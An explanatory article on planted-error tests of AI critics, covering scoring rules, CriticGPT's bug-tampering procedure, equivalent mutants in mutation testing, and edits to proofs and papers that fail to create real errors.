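# Equivalent mutants, second errors and pre-existing bugs in planted-error tests of AI critics

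## How planted-error tests work and what they assume

A planted-error test measures how well a reviewer, called the *critic*, finds mistakes. The tester puts a known mistake into a piece of work, such as a computer program, a proof or a scientific paper, and checks whether the critic reports it. The tester repeats this many times and counts how many of the planted errors the critic found. The critic can be a person, but today it is usually a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text.

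Software companies now run language models over proposed code changes to look for security holes, and some firms sell automated peer review. Anyone choosing among these tools needs to know what share of errors each one catches. To measure this, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30.

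Such numbers depend on the planted errors as well as on the critics. If ten of the hundred edits had accidentally left the papers correct, a perfect critic would find ninety errors, and the tester would record ten misses. It therefore helps to distinguish planted errors from insertions. A *planted error* is a mistake deliberately put into a piece of work so that testers know where it is. An *insertion* is the edit meant to create a planted error, whether or not it succeeds.

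### Why testers plant errors

Testers most want to measure recall, the share of the errors that the critic finds, and for that they need to know how many errors there are. Work that already contains mistakes is hard to use because nobody has a complete list of them. If a critic reports six real faults in a paper, it may have found all of them or a tenth of them.

Security researchers have come closest to doing without planted errors, because companies keep records of the vulnerabilities they fix. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 tasks from real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine large systems, including the Firefox browser. Eight language models had recall between 32.5% and 78.1%, but only known vulnerabilities counted towards those figures. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026),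 in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, built their test from vulnerabilities that Airbnb had confirmed and fixed, and they describe their list as "incomplete by construction". In one case the record described a leak of private messages through a single endpoint (an address where a service accepts requests). The critic reported eight problems, covering missing permission checks on five related endpoints. All eight could be genuine, but the test counted a miss because none was the problem on file.

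Known errors are also a skewed sample, because someone had to find them first. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared bugs that human raters had already caught in model-written code with bugs that people had planted in similar code. The caught bugs were less severe and easier for humans to spot.

Testers could try to complete the list of errors by asking human experts or by pooling the findings of many models. Litvak considered both but found neither satisfactory, because human peer review varies widely in quality and the models in a pool may all miss the same errors. His results support the second concern. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions, where he had removed information that a careful reader would want. If he had compiled his list from the pooled findings, it would have omitted those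 seven errors and the pool would have scored 100%.

Planting avoids the problem by setting the list of errors before the critic reads anything. The practice is much older than language models. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* used 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written for the same job, and produced 408 versions of them, each with one seeded error. It found that both the seeded errors and the programmers' own mistakes, called "indigenous" errors, could be arbitrarily hard to locate.

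### An example function

A short program can show what a planted error looks like. The Python function below takes a list of at least one number and returns the largest.

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The function starts by treating the first element as the largest so far. It then goes through the list and replaces that value whenever it reaches a larger one. Given [3, 7, 5], it starts with 3, replaces it with 7, keeps 7 when it reaches 5, and returns 7.

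Now a tester changes one character, turning the "greater than" sign into a "less than" sign:

```python
        if x < best:
```

The function now replaces the best so far whenever it reaches a *smaller* number. Given [3, 7, 5], it starts from 3, finds nothing smaller, and returns 3. It always returns the smallest number, so its answer is right only when all the numbers are equal. The tester writes a record of the edit: "The comparison in the fourth line is reversed, so the function returns the smallest number instead of the largest." The edited function and its record make one *item* of the test.

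A larger piece of work can contain several planted errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of how language models review one another's work, uses 30 pieces of work, each with five planted errors of different types. The record for each error gives its location, original text, replacement text, type, severity, description and correct answer.

### Recall, precision and the two scoring rules

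In a planted-error test, *recall* is the share of real planted errors that the critic finds. *Precision* is the share of the critic's reported errors that are real. If a test has ten real planted errors and the critic finds six, its recall is 60%. If the critic made twenty reports along the way and nine of them were true, its precision is 45%. (Nine can exceed six because a critic may also find true faults that nobody planted.)

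The list of planted errors is enough to calculate recall but not precision. The top-scoring system in Litvak's test caught 71 planted errors and made 512 comments. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were right, because the papers also had faults of their own that he did not assess. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, ran a similar test on papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, and found a best recall of 71.6%. They point out that a comment on a passage they never edited could be a false alarm or a correct report of an older mistake, and that only expert annotation can tell which.

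Even for recall, the tester has to decide what counts as finding an error. There are two common rules.

*Verdict scoring* credits the critic for calling the item faulty, whatever reason it gives. Suppose a critic says the function with the reversed comparison is faulty because it crashes on a list with only one number. The function actually handles such a list correctly, but the critic still gets the point. This rule takes little work to apply because nobody has to read explanations. However, a critic could reach perfect recall by calling everything faulty, so the tester also has to include unedited work and see whether the critic wrongly calls that faulty too.

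*Matched scoring* credits the critic only if it describes the recorded planted error. The answer about one-number lists gets no credit, while "the comparison is the wrong way round" does. This requires judging whether two descriptions refer to the same mistake, and testers use different standards for that. Nguyen and colleagues first use a program to check that the passage the critic quotes at least approximately contains the edited text. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 whether the critic's explanation identifies the same error, with 3 as the passing mark. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri instead have a language model decide whether a developer who acted on the critic's findings would have substantially reduced the known vulnerability. This test is more practical and arguably looser, since a developer can sometimes fix a fault by following advice that doesn't exactly identify it.

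Judging whether code contains an error can give very different results from naming the error. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers, which only judge whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, and critics, which write out their objections. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

### How OpenAI planted bugs for CriticGPT

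The procedure in that 2024 study is a useful model, even though the system it tested is long out of date. OpenAI built a critic, CriticGPT, from GPT-4 to help people judge code written by ChatGPT. Both training and testing the critic required code with known bugs.

OpenAI's researchers started with questions that users might put to ChatGPT, along with the model's answers. They kept answers that were at least half Python by line count and extracted the largest block of code from each. Paid contractors then inserted subtle bugs into the code, a step OpenAI calls "tampering". After inserting each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation of it as if they had just caught it while reviewing another programmer's code. Contractors were also supposed to confirm that an existing critic sometimes missed the bug, and OpenAI made some further quality checks.

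The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code. Three came from language models, and the fourth, the "gold critique", consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. In a manual form of matched scoring, the contractor rated whether each critique had pointed out each planted bug, on a scale from 1 (definitely missed) through 4 (unsure) to 7 (definitely included). The contractor also judged whether each critique had missed any severe problem, included trivial complaints, or reported a problem that did not exist.

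ChatGPT makes plenty of mistakes unaided, but critiques of its unaltered answers are harder to judge. Many answers contain no severe mistake, and when one does, a contractor may not notice that a critique has missed it. Contractors may also struggle to check an obscure claim in a critique. A planted bug lets them judge the narrower question of whether the critique caught that bug. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a plain-language account of the project, the person who had just inserted the bug could easily tell. The ratings support this, since contractors agreed with one another more often about whether a critique included the planted bug than about its other qualities. Contractors tended to score their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did, so for the final evaluation OpenAI made sure that nobody rated a critique they had written.

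### Four assumptions behind a clean item

The contractor's question, whether this critique named that bug, has a meaningful answer only if the item is what the tester takes it to be. A clean item satisfies four assumptions:

1. The edit makes the work wrong.
2. The edit makes the work wrong in one way only.
3. The work was correct before the edit.
4. The record describes the error accurately.

The reversed comparison in the example function satisfies all of these assumptions. In practice, each can fail without the tester noticing, and how much this distorts the results depends partly on the scoring rule.

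An edit meant to plant an error can leave the work correct. Such a *non-error insertion* penalises good judgement under either rule, because a critic that rightly finds nothing wrong is scored as missing an error. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of 713 paper-error pairs with errors inserted by language models, acknowledges that there is "no guarantee that all errors are fully valid".

Each insertion must make the work wrong in only one way, so an item with five planted errors can still be clean. An item is not clean if an edit also creates a *second error*, a further mistake that the tester did not intend. A critic that reports the second error but misses the recorded one has found a real mistake. Verdict scoring gives it the point and matched scoring does not, but the tester cannot tell from either result whether the critic could find the recorded error.

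The assumption that the original was correct is often the hardest to establish, partly because "correct" needs a standard. Software testers call this standard an *oracle*. It can be anything that determines whether behaviour is right or wrong, such as a set of tests, a trusted program or a written specification. For the example function, the oracle is the one-sentence description above the code, which includes the words "at least one number". The function would crash on an empty list, which has no first element, but those words put that case outside the function's job. Without them, the original would arguably contain a *pre-existing error*, a mistake that was there before any insertion. The CriticGPT contractors started from code that ChatGPT had written, and OpenAI collected naturally occurring bugs from the same source, so some of the "correct" originals very likely had bugs too.

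The accuracy of the record matters most for matched scoring. If the tester had described the reversed comparison as "the function fails on negative numbers", a critic that correctly said the comparison was backwards might get no credit. Verdict scoring doesn't use the description, so the mistake would do no harm there. *When Does a Second Model Help?* recorded each error when it was injected, and no independent annotators reviewed the records. But the records keep the original text beside the replacement, so someone else can at least check the description against the change.

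Software engineers ran into these problems decades ago in *mutation testing*, which plants bugs in a program to grade its test suite, the collection of automatic tests meant to catch bugs. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the method to a student paper of 1971. They call an edited program a *mutant* and say that a test *kills* a mutant if the mutant and the original give different results on it. An *equivalent mutant* is one that no test can kill because it always behaves like the original. The standard procedure already guards against two of the failures above. Testers must run the original program against the tests and repair it if it fails before they try any mutants, and they must leave equivalent mutants out of the total when they compute the score.

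## Code edits that do not create a bug

To leave equivalent mutants out of the total, a tester first has to know which mutants are equivalent. Two programs are *equivalent* if they give the same output for every valid input. Writing P for the original program and P′ for the edited one, the condition is

P′(x) = P(x) for every valid input x.

"Output" means everything a user of the program can observe, including printed text, error messages and whether the program finishes. Valid inputs are those the specification covers, so the empty list isn't a valid input for the example function `largest`.

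A planted-error test depends on whether the edited program is wrong, which is a slightly different question from whether it is equivalent to the original. Suppose the specification accepts a set of outputs A(x) for each valid input x. An insertion fails to create an error if the edited program's output P′(x) belongs to A(x) for every valid x. When the original program is correct, every equivalent mutant meets this condition because it gives the same correct outputs. An edited program can also meet it by giving different correct outputs, if the specification allows more than one.

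### One edit under three specifications

In `largest`, change "greater than" to "greater than or equal to":

```python
        if x >= best:
```

The function now also replaces the best value so far when it meets an equal one. Given [3, 7, 7], it swaps the first 7 for the second and returns 7, as before. Swapping a number for an equal number never changes which value is largest, so the mutant is equivalent. (Even here "the same output" needs some care. Python treats 1 and 1.0 as equal, so given [1, 1.0] the original returns 1 and the mutant returns 1.0. The two are the same number but look different on the screen.)

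The next function returns the position of the largest number instead of the number itself. Python counts positions from 0.

```python
def position_of_largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        if numbers[i] > numbers[best]:
            best = i
    return best
```

Given [3, 7, 7], this function returns 1, the position of the first 7. Changing its "greater than" comparison to "greater than or equal to" makes it return 2, the position of the second 7. This edit creates a bug if the specification requires the first position of the maximum. If the specification allows any position of the maximum, the edited function is still correct, although it is not equivalent to the original.

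Tests can mislead in that last case. If a programmer wrote the tests by recording what the original code returned, there may be one that checks for a return value of 1, which kills the mutant. The failure proves that the behaviour changed, but whether the change is wrong depends on the specification.

Real programs often lack a specification precise enough to settle whether an edit creates a bug. Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2025) met this problem in *LLMorpheus* when they inspected the output of their tool of the same name, which blanks out a piece of JavaScript code and asks a language model for buggy replacements. One mutant sent a log message to the warning channel instead of the error channel, and others reworded error messages. The researchers labelled these cases "unknown" because only the developers could say whether such changes broke anything. The unknown cases made up 9 of the 517 LLMorpheus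 mutants inspected, and 30 of 430 from StrykerJS, a conventional tool that applies fixed editing rules.

### Why no algorithm can decide equivalence

We could show that the first edit to `largest` was harmless with a one-line argument. But no algorithm can determine whether two programs behave the same for every pair of programs, because it could also be used to solve the *halting problem*, which is determining whether a given program will ever finish.

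Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves the halting problem for all programs. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The algorithm would be wrong either way, because the program would loop forever if predicted to finish and stop if predicted to run forever.

To connect this with mutants, take any program Q and write a small function around it:

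```python
def has_finished(n):
    if stops_within(Q, n):
        return 1
    return 0
```

n is a whole number, and `stops_within` runs Q for at most n steps and reports whether it finished. This helper is easy to write and always finishes. Suppose the planted "bug" changes `return 1` to `return 0`. The mutant returns 0 for every n, while the original returns 1 if Q finishes within n steps and 0 otherwise. The two are therefore equivalent exactly when Q never finishes. A method that could classify this one-character edit correctly for every Q would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

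The proof rules out a method that works for all programs, but many mutants are easy to classify. If a program accepts finitely many inputs and always finishes, trying every input would work in principle, but a function of two 64-bit integers already has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to test.

A single input on which the two programs differ proves that they are not equivalent, but testing cannot prove that they are equivalent, because they could agree on a million inputs and differ on the next. In the early 1980s, theorists related this problem to the question of when a set of tests can show that a program is correct.

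People still have to classify many mutants by hand. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) cites one project in which classifying a mutant took 15 minutes, and another that spent six person-months on 1,230 mutants. The time this takes helps explain why most published rates of equivalent mutants come from small samples.

### Duplicates, survivors and hidden changes

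Some mutants look equivalent without being so, and testers sometimes count other harmless edits separately.

A *duplicate* is a mutant whose text is identical to the original or to another mutant. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) separate duplicates from equivalent mutants because a plain text comparison finds duplicates. Rule-based tools produced none in that study, while about 9% of the language-model tools' output was duplicates. In a planted-error test, a copy of the original contains no planted error, while a copy of another mutant may contain a valid one that the tester would then count twice.

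A *surviving mutant* is one that the current tests fail to kill. Every equivalent mutant survives, but so do many real bugs. If the only test of `largest` uses the list [4, 4] and expects 4, the version with the reversed comparison passes, although it is wrong on almost every other list. Wang and colleagues sampled 95 survivors that GPT-4o had written and judged that only 11 were equivalent and the other 84 changed the program's behaviour. Of those 84, 53 were in code that no test ran, 16 ran without affecting the program's memory during the tests, and 15 affected it without making any test fail.

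The reverse can also happen, when an edit visibly changes what goes on inside a program but never its output. In `largest`, replace the first line of the body so that the search starts from the last element:

```python
    best = numbers[-1]
```

Given [3, 7, 5], the variable `best` now starts at 5 instead of 3, but it still ends at 7 because the loop goes through the whole list. This mutant differs from the original under *weak* mutation testing, since the edit changed the program's internal state, but it is equivalent under *strong* mutation testing, which requires the difference to reach the output.

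A planted-error test normally needs the strong standard, because an internal difference that never reaches the output doesn't harm the program's users. Whether an edit creates a bug can still depend on how much of the program the item contains. Suppose an edit makes a helper function return −5 instead of 5, and the only code that calls the helper takes the absolute value. The whole program still works, but if the item contains only the helper and a specification that calls for 5, the edit has created a bug.

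Not all researchers use the strong standard. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) describe ACH, a system that uses a language model to write privacy bugs into copies of Meta's code and then generates tests to catch them. When they checked mutants by hand, they used the weak standard, which suits tests of small units of code and doesn't require tracing every change to an output. Their count of equivalent mutants therefore leaves out edits that affect the program internally but never change its output.

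### How an edit ends up doing nothing

The simplest case is an edit to dead code, which has no effect because no path through the program reaches that code. An edit to a value also has no effect if the program overwrites the value before using it. For example, changing `total = 0` to `total = 1` does nothing if the next line sets `total` to 5.

Removing a redundant check also does not create a bug. On its first pass, the loop in `largest` compares the first number with itself. An edit that makes the loop start at the second number removes only this comparison. If a tester recorded the edit as "the loop skips the first element", the description would be accurate, but the edit would not have created an error.

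An edit can also be equivalent because the inputs that would expose a difference never occur. Tip and colleagues discuss an edit to a condition that checks whether the variable `handler` is missing. The original condition holds for any value that JavaScript treats as false, including zero, null and the empty string. The edited one holds only when the value is undefined. The two behave alike if `handler` is never set to one of the other false values, and checking this means tracing every place in the program that sets it. In Wang and colleagues' study, one mutant replaced a number with a call to an inherited method, and the reviewers went to a different file to check whether the method always returned that number.

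Language models produce equivalent mutants in additional ways because they can write any code instead of following a fixed rule. Often they refactor, changing how the code is written but not what it does. Tip and colleagues found models swapping one text-slicing function for a near-identical one, adding search-pattern options that had no effect in that code, and passing extra arguments that JavaScript ignores. These and two similar kinds of edit accounted for about 40% of the 105 equivalent mutants in the study. Tip and colleagues warn that some edits of the same form do change behaviour, so a filter would have to examine the surrounding code.

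A model may also add only comments and leave the code unchanged. This was true of 93 of the 137 equivalent mutants in the sample that Foster and colleagues checked by hand, according to their table (their text gives 61%, or about 84). One such comment described a bug caused by a missing check for inactive users, though the code behaved as before. A critic that relies on the comment will report the bug on record and get credit, even under matched scoring, for finding an error that isn't there.

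### How common equivalent mutants are

Published rates of equivalent mutants run from about 1% to nearly 40%. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts their share in real-world development at 4% to 39%. It cites an earlier work for this range rather than measuring it, and does not explain how the range was obtained. *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2024), which the 2026 study extends, gives the same two numbers more cautiously, saying that the rate "might lie between" them. The range is a reasonable warning that rates vary, but a poor basis for estimating the rate in any particular test.

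The benchmark that Shu and colleagues used for their own experiments contains 3,302 pairs of Java programs, of which 499 (15%) are equivalent, and 1,088 pairs of C programs, of which 907 (83%) are equivalent. It combines several older collections, whose makers had their own reasons for choosing what to include, so the 83% doesn't measure how often an edit to a C program is harmless.

Three studies in which people labelled mutants by hand are more informative. Wang and colleagues took about 96 compilable mutants from each of 15 setups, which combined various tools and models. They first ran each project's tests, since a mutant that fails a test cannot be equivalent. This removed 860 of the 1,437 mutants, and two of the researchers independently judged the remaining 577. The two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) and settled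 their differences by discussion.

The work took each of them about thirteen hours, or roughly 80 seconds per mutant, compared with the 15 minutes reported elsewhere. Most of these judgements may be easy, since Foster and colleagues found that equivalence took noticeable thought in only 10 of the 381 mutants they examined. The pace would be worrying if most mutants were subtle.

The table puts the hand-labelled results side by side. The figures for Wang and colleagues pool their samples across tools.

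| Study | Who or what wrote the mutants | Mutants sampled | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two rule-based tools | All that compile | 3 of 193 (1.6%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Language models, 11 setups | All that compile | 52 of 1,054 (4.9%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Language models, 11 setups | Survivors only | 131 of 1,042 (12.6%) |
| Tip and colleagues | StrykerJS (rule-based) | Survivors only | 5 of 430 (1.2%) |
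| Tip and colleagues | LLMorpheus | Survivors only | 105 of 517 (20.3%) |
| Foster and colleagues | Meta's ACH | Survivors only, without unchanged copies | 137 of 381 (36.0%) |

Both studies that compared the two kinds of tool found more equivalent mutants among those written by language models. The size of the difference is less certain because, with about 96 mutants per setup, the sampling error for any one tool is larger than most of the gaps between tools. The share of equivalent mutants ranged from 3.1% to 10.6% across the language-model setups and was highest for StarChat-β, a small open model. Stronger models did not reliably produce fewer equivalent mutants. DeepSeek-V3 had 6 in its sample, and the older GPT-3.5 had 4.

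Much of the spread in the table comes from the choice of denominator. Tests never kill an equivalent mutant, so removing the killed mutants leaves all the equivalent ones in a smaller pool. If *e* is the share of all mutants that are equivalent and *s* is the share that survive, then equivalent mutants make up *e*/*s* of the survivors.

Wang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, using their own prompt, show this well. The tests killed 73.7% of the mutants, so 26.3% survived. In the sample of survivors, 11 of 95 were equivalent, or 11.6%. Multiplying 11.6% by 26.3% gives 3.0% of all mutants. When the researchers sampled from all the compilable mutants instead, they found 3 in 96, or 3.1%. (Agreement this close is partly luck with samples of that size.)

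The 20% for LLMorpheus also reflects how Tip and colleagues sampled. They inspected up to 50 survivors in each of 13 projects, so a project with few survivors could count for nearly as much as one with many. The library q supplied 1,792 of the 3,155 survivors, and only 2 of the 50 inspected there were equivalent. In spacl-core, 18 of the 39 survivors were equivalent. Weighting each project by its number of survivors lowers the overall share from 20% to about 9%. Counting the killed mutants as well lowers it to about 4% of all the mutants LLMorpheus produced. That is close to what Wang and colleagues found when they adapted the same tool to Java and ran it with two newer models: 3 and 4 equivalent mutants in samples of 96, or about 3% and 4%.

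Meta's 36% is harder to reconcile with the others, though the way ACH works probably explains a good part of the difference. For each class (a unit of code), ACH generates mutants until one compiles and passes the existing tests. Real bugs are often discarded because they fail a test, but an edit that does nothing always passes. ACH also prompts the model for a privacy bug in every method, even those unrelated to privacy. Foster and colleagues report that a quarter of the 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed were exact copies of the original, which they left out of the hand-checked sample. If that sample is representative of the remaining mutants, about half of all those that compiled and passed did not change the code's behaviour.

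With the denominators in view, it is easier to judge a recent claim that equivalent mutants hardly matter. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, call their proportion "typically negligible in practice". They cite the LLMorpheus paper and the 2024 study, all seven of whose authors also worked on the new paper. They use the claim to simplify the *mutation score*, the share of mutants that a test suite kills. Strictly, the score is

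killed mutants ÷ (compilable mutants − duplicates − equivalent mutants),

and they drop the last term because nobody can compute it exactly. For their purpose this is defensible. Suppose tests kill 75 of 100 distinct mutants and 5 of the rest are equivalent. The simplified score is 75%, and the strict score is 75 out of 95, or 79%. When researchers compare tools whose scores differ by much more than that, an error of four points may not change the conclusion.

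But the approximation holds only for a set that includes the killed mutants. A tester who wants challenging bugs might keep only the mutants that survive a project's tests. About one in eight of those would be equivalent at the pooled rate in the 2024 study.

The harm an equivalent mutant does also depends on how it is used. At Meta, engineers review the tests that ACH writes, each of which has already killed a mutant. No test can kill an equivalent mutant, so it wastes some computing time but never reaches an engineer. In a planted-error test, the same mutant becomes an item recorded as containing a bug that the critic should find, even though the edit created no bug.

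The rate of equivalent mutants from rule-based tools is also unsettled. Foster and colleagues quote 10% to 15% from earlier literature, while the 2024 study found 1% to 2% and cites another team's hand-labelled estimate of about 3% for one of the same tools. The software engineer Mark Harman co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival camps. Different definitions of equivalence may explain some of it. Some earlier definitions, for example, did not separate duplicates from equivalent mutants, though that can't explain much if rule-based tools produce hardly any duplicates.

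All the hand-labelled rates for language models come from models released by the end of 2024. Newer models may make fewer edits that create no bug, or such edits may be subtler and take longer to recognise. The studies also measured tools built for mutation testing, which typically make small changes at chosen places in the code. Someone who asks a current model for "a subtle bug" in a long program would need to label a sample of the results to learn how often its edits create no bug.

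## Changed steps and claims that are still correct

A tester who suspects that an edit didn't change a program's behavior can run both versions and look for an input that gives different outputs. Proofs, worked solutions, scientific papers and financial reports can't be run, so someone has to read the edited text and judge whether it is wrong.

In reasoning and documents, a non-error insertion is an edit after which every claim is still true and every inference still holds. An inference holds if its conclusion follows from its premises. The definition needs both conditions because an argument can have a true conclusion but bad reasoning, or good reasoning but a false premise.

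### Five edits that create no error

In the simplest case, the tester replaces a step with another valid step. Suppose a worked solution calculates 25 × 16 as 25 × 10 + 25 × 6 = 250 + 150 = 400, and a tester replaces the working with 100 × 4 = 400. The new step multiplies one number by four and divides the other by four, which doesn't change the product. If the tester records the error as "the solution multiplies the wrong numbers", the record is wrong because the solution is still correct.

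An edit can also change a number whose exact value doesn't matter. To prove that there is no largest whole number, we can suppose that N is the largest and observe that N + 1 is larger. Changing N + 1 to N + 2 leaves the proof valid, because it only needs a whole number larger than N.

This differs from changing a number that reports a fact. If a paper reports 64 participants and a tester changes every mention to 61, the paper now contains a false claim, so the edit is an error under the definition. But if no other figure depends on the number of participants, no critic could find the error by reading the paper. Testers therefore usually also require that a reader be able to identify the error from the text.

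A weakened claim may still be true. The product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6 (for example, 4 × 5 × 6 = 120). A tester who changes "divisible by 6" to "divisible by 3" makes the claim less informative, but it is still true. The edit does create an error if the next line uses the claim to conclude that one sixth of the product is a whole number, because divisibility by 3 doesn't guarantee that.

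Changing a convention doesn't introduce an error if the tester changes it everywhere. Suppose an income statement lists revenue of 500 and costs of −380, and gives profit as their sum, 120. A tester could write the costs as 380 and describe profit as revenue minus costs, and the statement would still be correct. If the tester removes the minus sign but still describes profit as the sum, the statement is wrong, because 500 and 380 add up to 880, not 120.

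The hardest edits to classify are those that are wrong only under an unstated assumption. Suppose a report says that €1,000 invested at 4% a year will be worth €1,081.60 after two years, and a tester changes this to €1,080. The original figure is correct for compound interest, and the new one is correct for simple interest, which is earned only on the initial €1,000. Most financial readers would assume compounding and call the edit an error, but if the report never specifies the type of interest, a critic that accepts €1,080 has not clearly missed an error.

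### Why a correct final answer is not enough

A bad step in a proof or worked solution is an error even if the final answer is still correct, because the reasoning is part of what the reader is given. In a program, by contrast, an internal change that never affects the output usually harms nobody.

Suppose a worked solution simplifies 16/64 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, which gives 1/4. A tester changes the explanation to "cancel the 6 in the top with the 6 in the bottom". The answer is still correct, but the method is invalid. It would turn 36/64 into 3/4 instead of 9/16.

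A changed answer doesn't prove there is an error either. If the original solution ends with 2/3 and the edited one with "0.667, to three decimal places", both are correct unless the question asked for a fraction. A tester who kept only the insertions that changed the final answer would discard the invalid cancellation and might keep the harmless rounding.

### Errors that undermine a claim

*FLAWS* counts an edit to a scientific paper as a planted error only if it undermines one of that paper's key claims. This should exclude most changes to numbers that nothing depends on.

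The researchers used two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, to insert errors into 623 machine-learning papers that had passed peer review. Each model listed a paper's main falsifiable claims. For each claim, it then edited one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error and explained what was wrong. The instructions required the error to be identifiable from the text alone and ruled out obvious contradictions between neighbouring sentences.

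A fresh copy of the same model then checked each edit and was told to reject any whose text pointed out the error, that only highlighted an existing weakness, or that introduced no error. This check removed only 66 of 13,179 edits. The researchers discarded most of the rest as too easy, and some of the edited papers failed to compile. GPT-5 did best of the five models they tested on the finished benchmark, locating 39.1% of the errors when allowed to quote up to ten passages per paper.

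People examined 118 of the errors, one from each inserting model for each of 59 papers, to check whether they were real. They accepted 53 of the 59 errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of the 59 from GPT-5. The eight rejected edits restated assumptions, reframed simplifications or pointed out limitations that the paper already had. The automatic check should have caught these edits. The instructions were to insert an error that "undermines or weakens" the claim, which may have encouraged such edits, since being more candid about a claim's limits also weakens it.

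Two annotators also independently judged the 58 errors in 29 of these papers, chosen at random. They agreed on every error, accepting 57 and rejecting one that nobody could have identified from the paper alone. The researchers cite the resulting 1.7% rate of invalid errors when they discuss the benchmark's limitations. The larger check gives 6.8%, which is a more cautious figure to plan with, though both samples are small.

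Even an edit that passed every filter can depend on an unstated assumption. One paper in the benchmark studies reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's papers. The assignment system scores each reviewer-paper pair using their text similarity T, which measures, from 0 to 1, how well the paper fits the reviewer's expertise. Reviewers can also bid for papers they want. In the original, a bid doubles the score from T/2 to T. In the edited version, a bid adds 0.1 instead.

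A bid originally raised the score from 0.26 to 0.52 at a text similarity of 0.52, the average in one of the paper's datasets. After the edit, a bid raises the score only to 0.36. According to the recorded explanation, this bonus is often too small to override text similarity, so the colluders could not have succeeded as often as the paper reports.

That may be right, but it depends on how close the competing reviewers are. A bonus of 0.1 outweighs any gap in text similarity smaller than 0.2. If most gaps are smaller than that, bidding would still work well. For pairings with a text similarity below 0.2, a bid raises the score more under the edited formula than under the original. The edit does misreport the formula the experimenters used, but readers can't see that unless the paper describes the effect of a bid elsewhere.

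The benchmark scores a critic on whether it quotes the right passage, not on its explanation. Grok 4 received credit on this item because one of the seven passages it quoted contained the edited formula. A critic could therefore get credit on a non-error insertion by quoting the edited passage for an unrelated reason.

### Looking for evidence elsewhere in the paper

Nguyen and colleagues put more of the burden of proof on the rest of the paper. They built their test in five stages:

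1. *Extract.* A program finds places in the paper where an error could go, such as equations, definitions, proofs and paragraphs about experiments.
2. *Generate.* A language model chooses some of these places, writes the replacement text and explains how a careful reader could detect the error from the paper alone.
3. *Validate.* A program rejects replacements that are identical to the original, overlap another edit or would garble the paper's source code.
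4. *Verify.* A second language model compares each edit with the surrounding text and with related passages elsewhere in the paper, and decides whether it is a substantive error.
5. *Inject.* A program puts the surviving edits into the paper.

The fourth stage is the main defence against inserted changes that aren't errors. The model answers four yes-or-no questions about each edit. An edit is kept only if the model judges that the new text is well formed, that there is specific evidence to check it against, that it contradicts that evidence, and that the change is not merely cosmetic or like a typo.

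These questions catch several of the harmless edits described above. For example, renaming the counter in a sum from *i* to *j* throughout doesn't change the result, so the checklist rejects the edit as cosmetic. It also rejects small changes in hedging that leave the conclusion the same, and parameter changes where the new value still satisfies the limits that the paper sets.

The checklist doesn't require a conflicting passage as evidence when a methodological mistake is clear on its own, such as treating a *p*-value as the probability that there is no effect. A *p*-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect.

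However, the checking model receives only about 200 characters of the paper on either side of the edit and up to five short extracts that share terms with the edited text. If the paper states a relevant assumption in different words ten pages earlier, the extracts may not include it.

The first model generated 3,670 edits, and 3,365 of them remained in the finished test. One of the researchers examined 40 of these, ten from each of four broad types of error, and judged 33 to be valid errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. The sample is too small to estimate the rate of valid errors precisely.

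Some planted errors came from changing only part of a number. In one case, an edit meant to alter 5 × 10⁻⁶ produced "5 × 10⁻¹²10⁻⁶", which looks like a typing mistake rather than a different measurement. Others were claims about results that no identifiable passage contradicted. Nguyen and colleagues describe these as unsupported rather than provably wrong. A critic could reasonably ask for evidence, but neither the critic nor the tester could show the claim was false.

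These ambiguous cases make it hard to compare Nguyen and colleagues' test with *FLAWS*, whose human checkers reported errors only as valid or invalid. The test's failure rate is 5% if the ambiguous edits count as valid, slightly below the 6.8% for *FLAWS*, and 17.5% if they count as invalid.

### Deleting information

Litvak also deleted information from his psychology papers. This raises a different problem from edits that change a paper's claims, because every remaining sentence may still be true.

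He began with a list of 62 types of error, covering statistics, measurement, causal claims and how far results generalise, and drawn partly from an existing checklist for spotting problems in clinical trials. His first errors were too easy for the models, and he found he had to delete material from the papers to make the test harder. He removed a statistical transformation required by one paper's *meta-analysis*, a combined analysis of several studies. He also removed the sentence in another paper that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure.

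Deleting a transformation that an analysis needs damages the reasoning, because the conclusion no longer follows from the method as described. Other deletions only leave the reader less informed. For example, Litvak removed from one paper the details of preregistration (a public plan that researchers file before a study) and a statement that the paper reported all measures, experimental manipulations and exclusions. None of the systems flagged these deletions.

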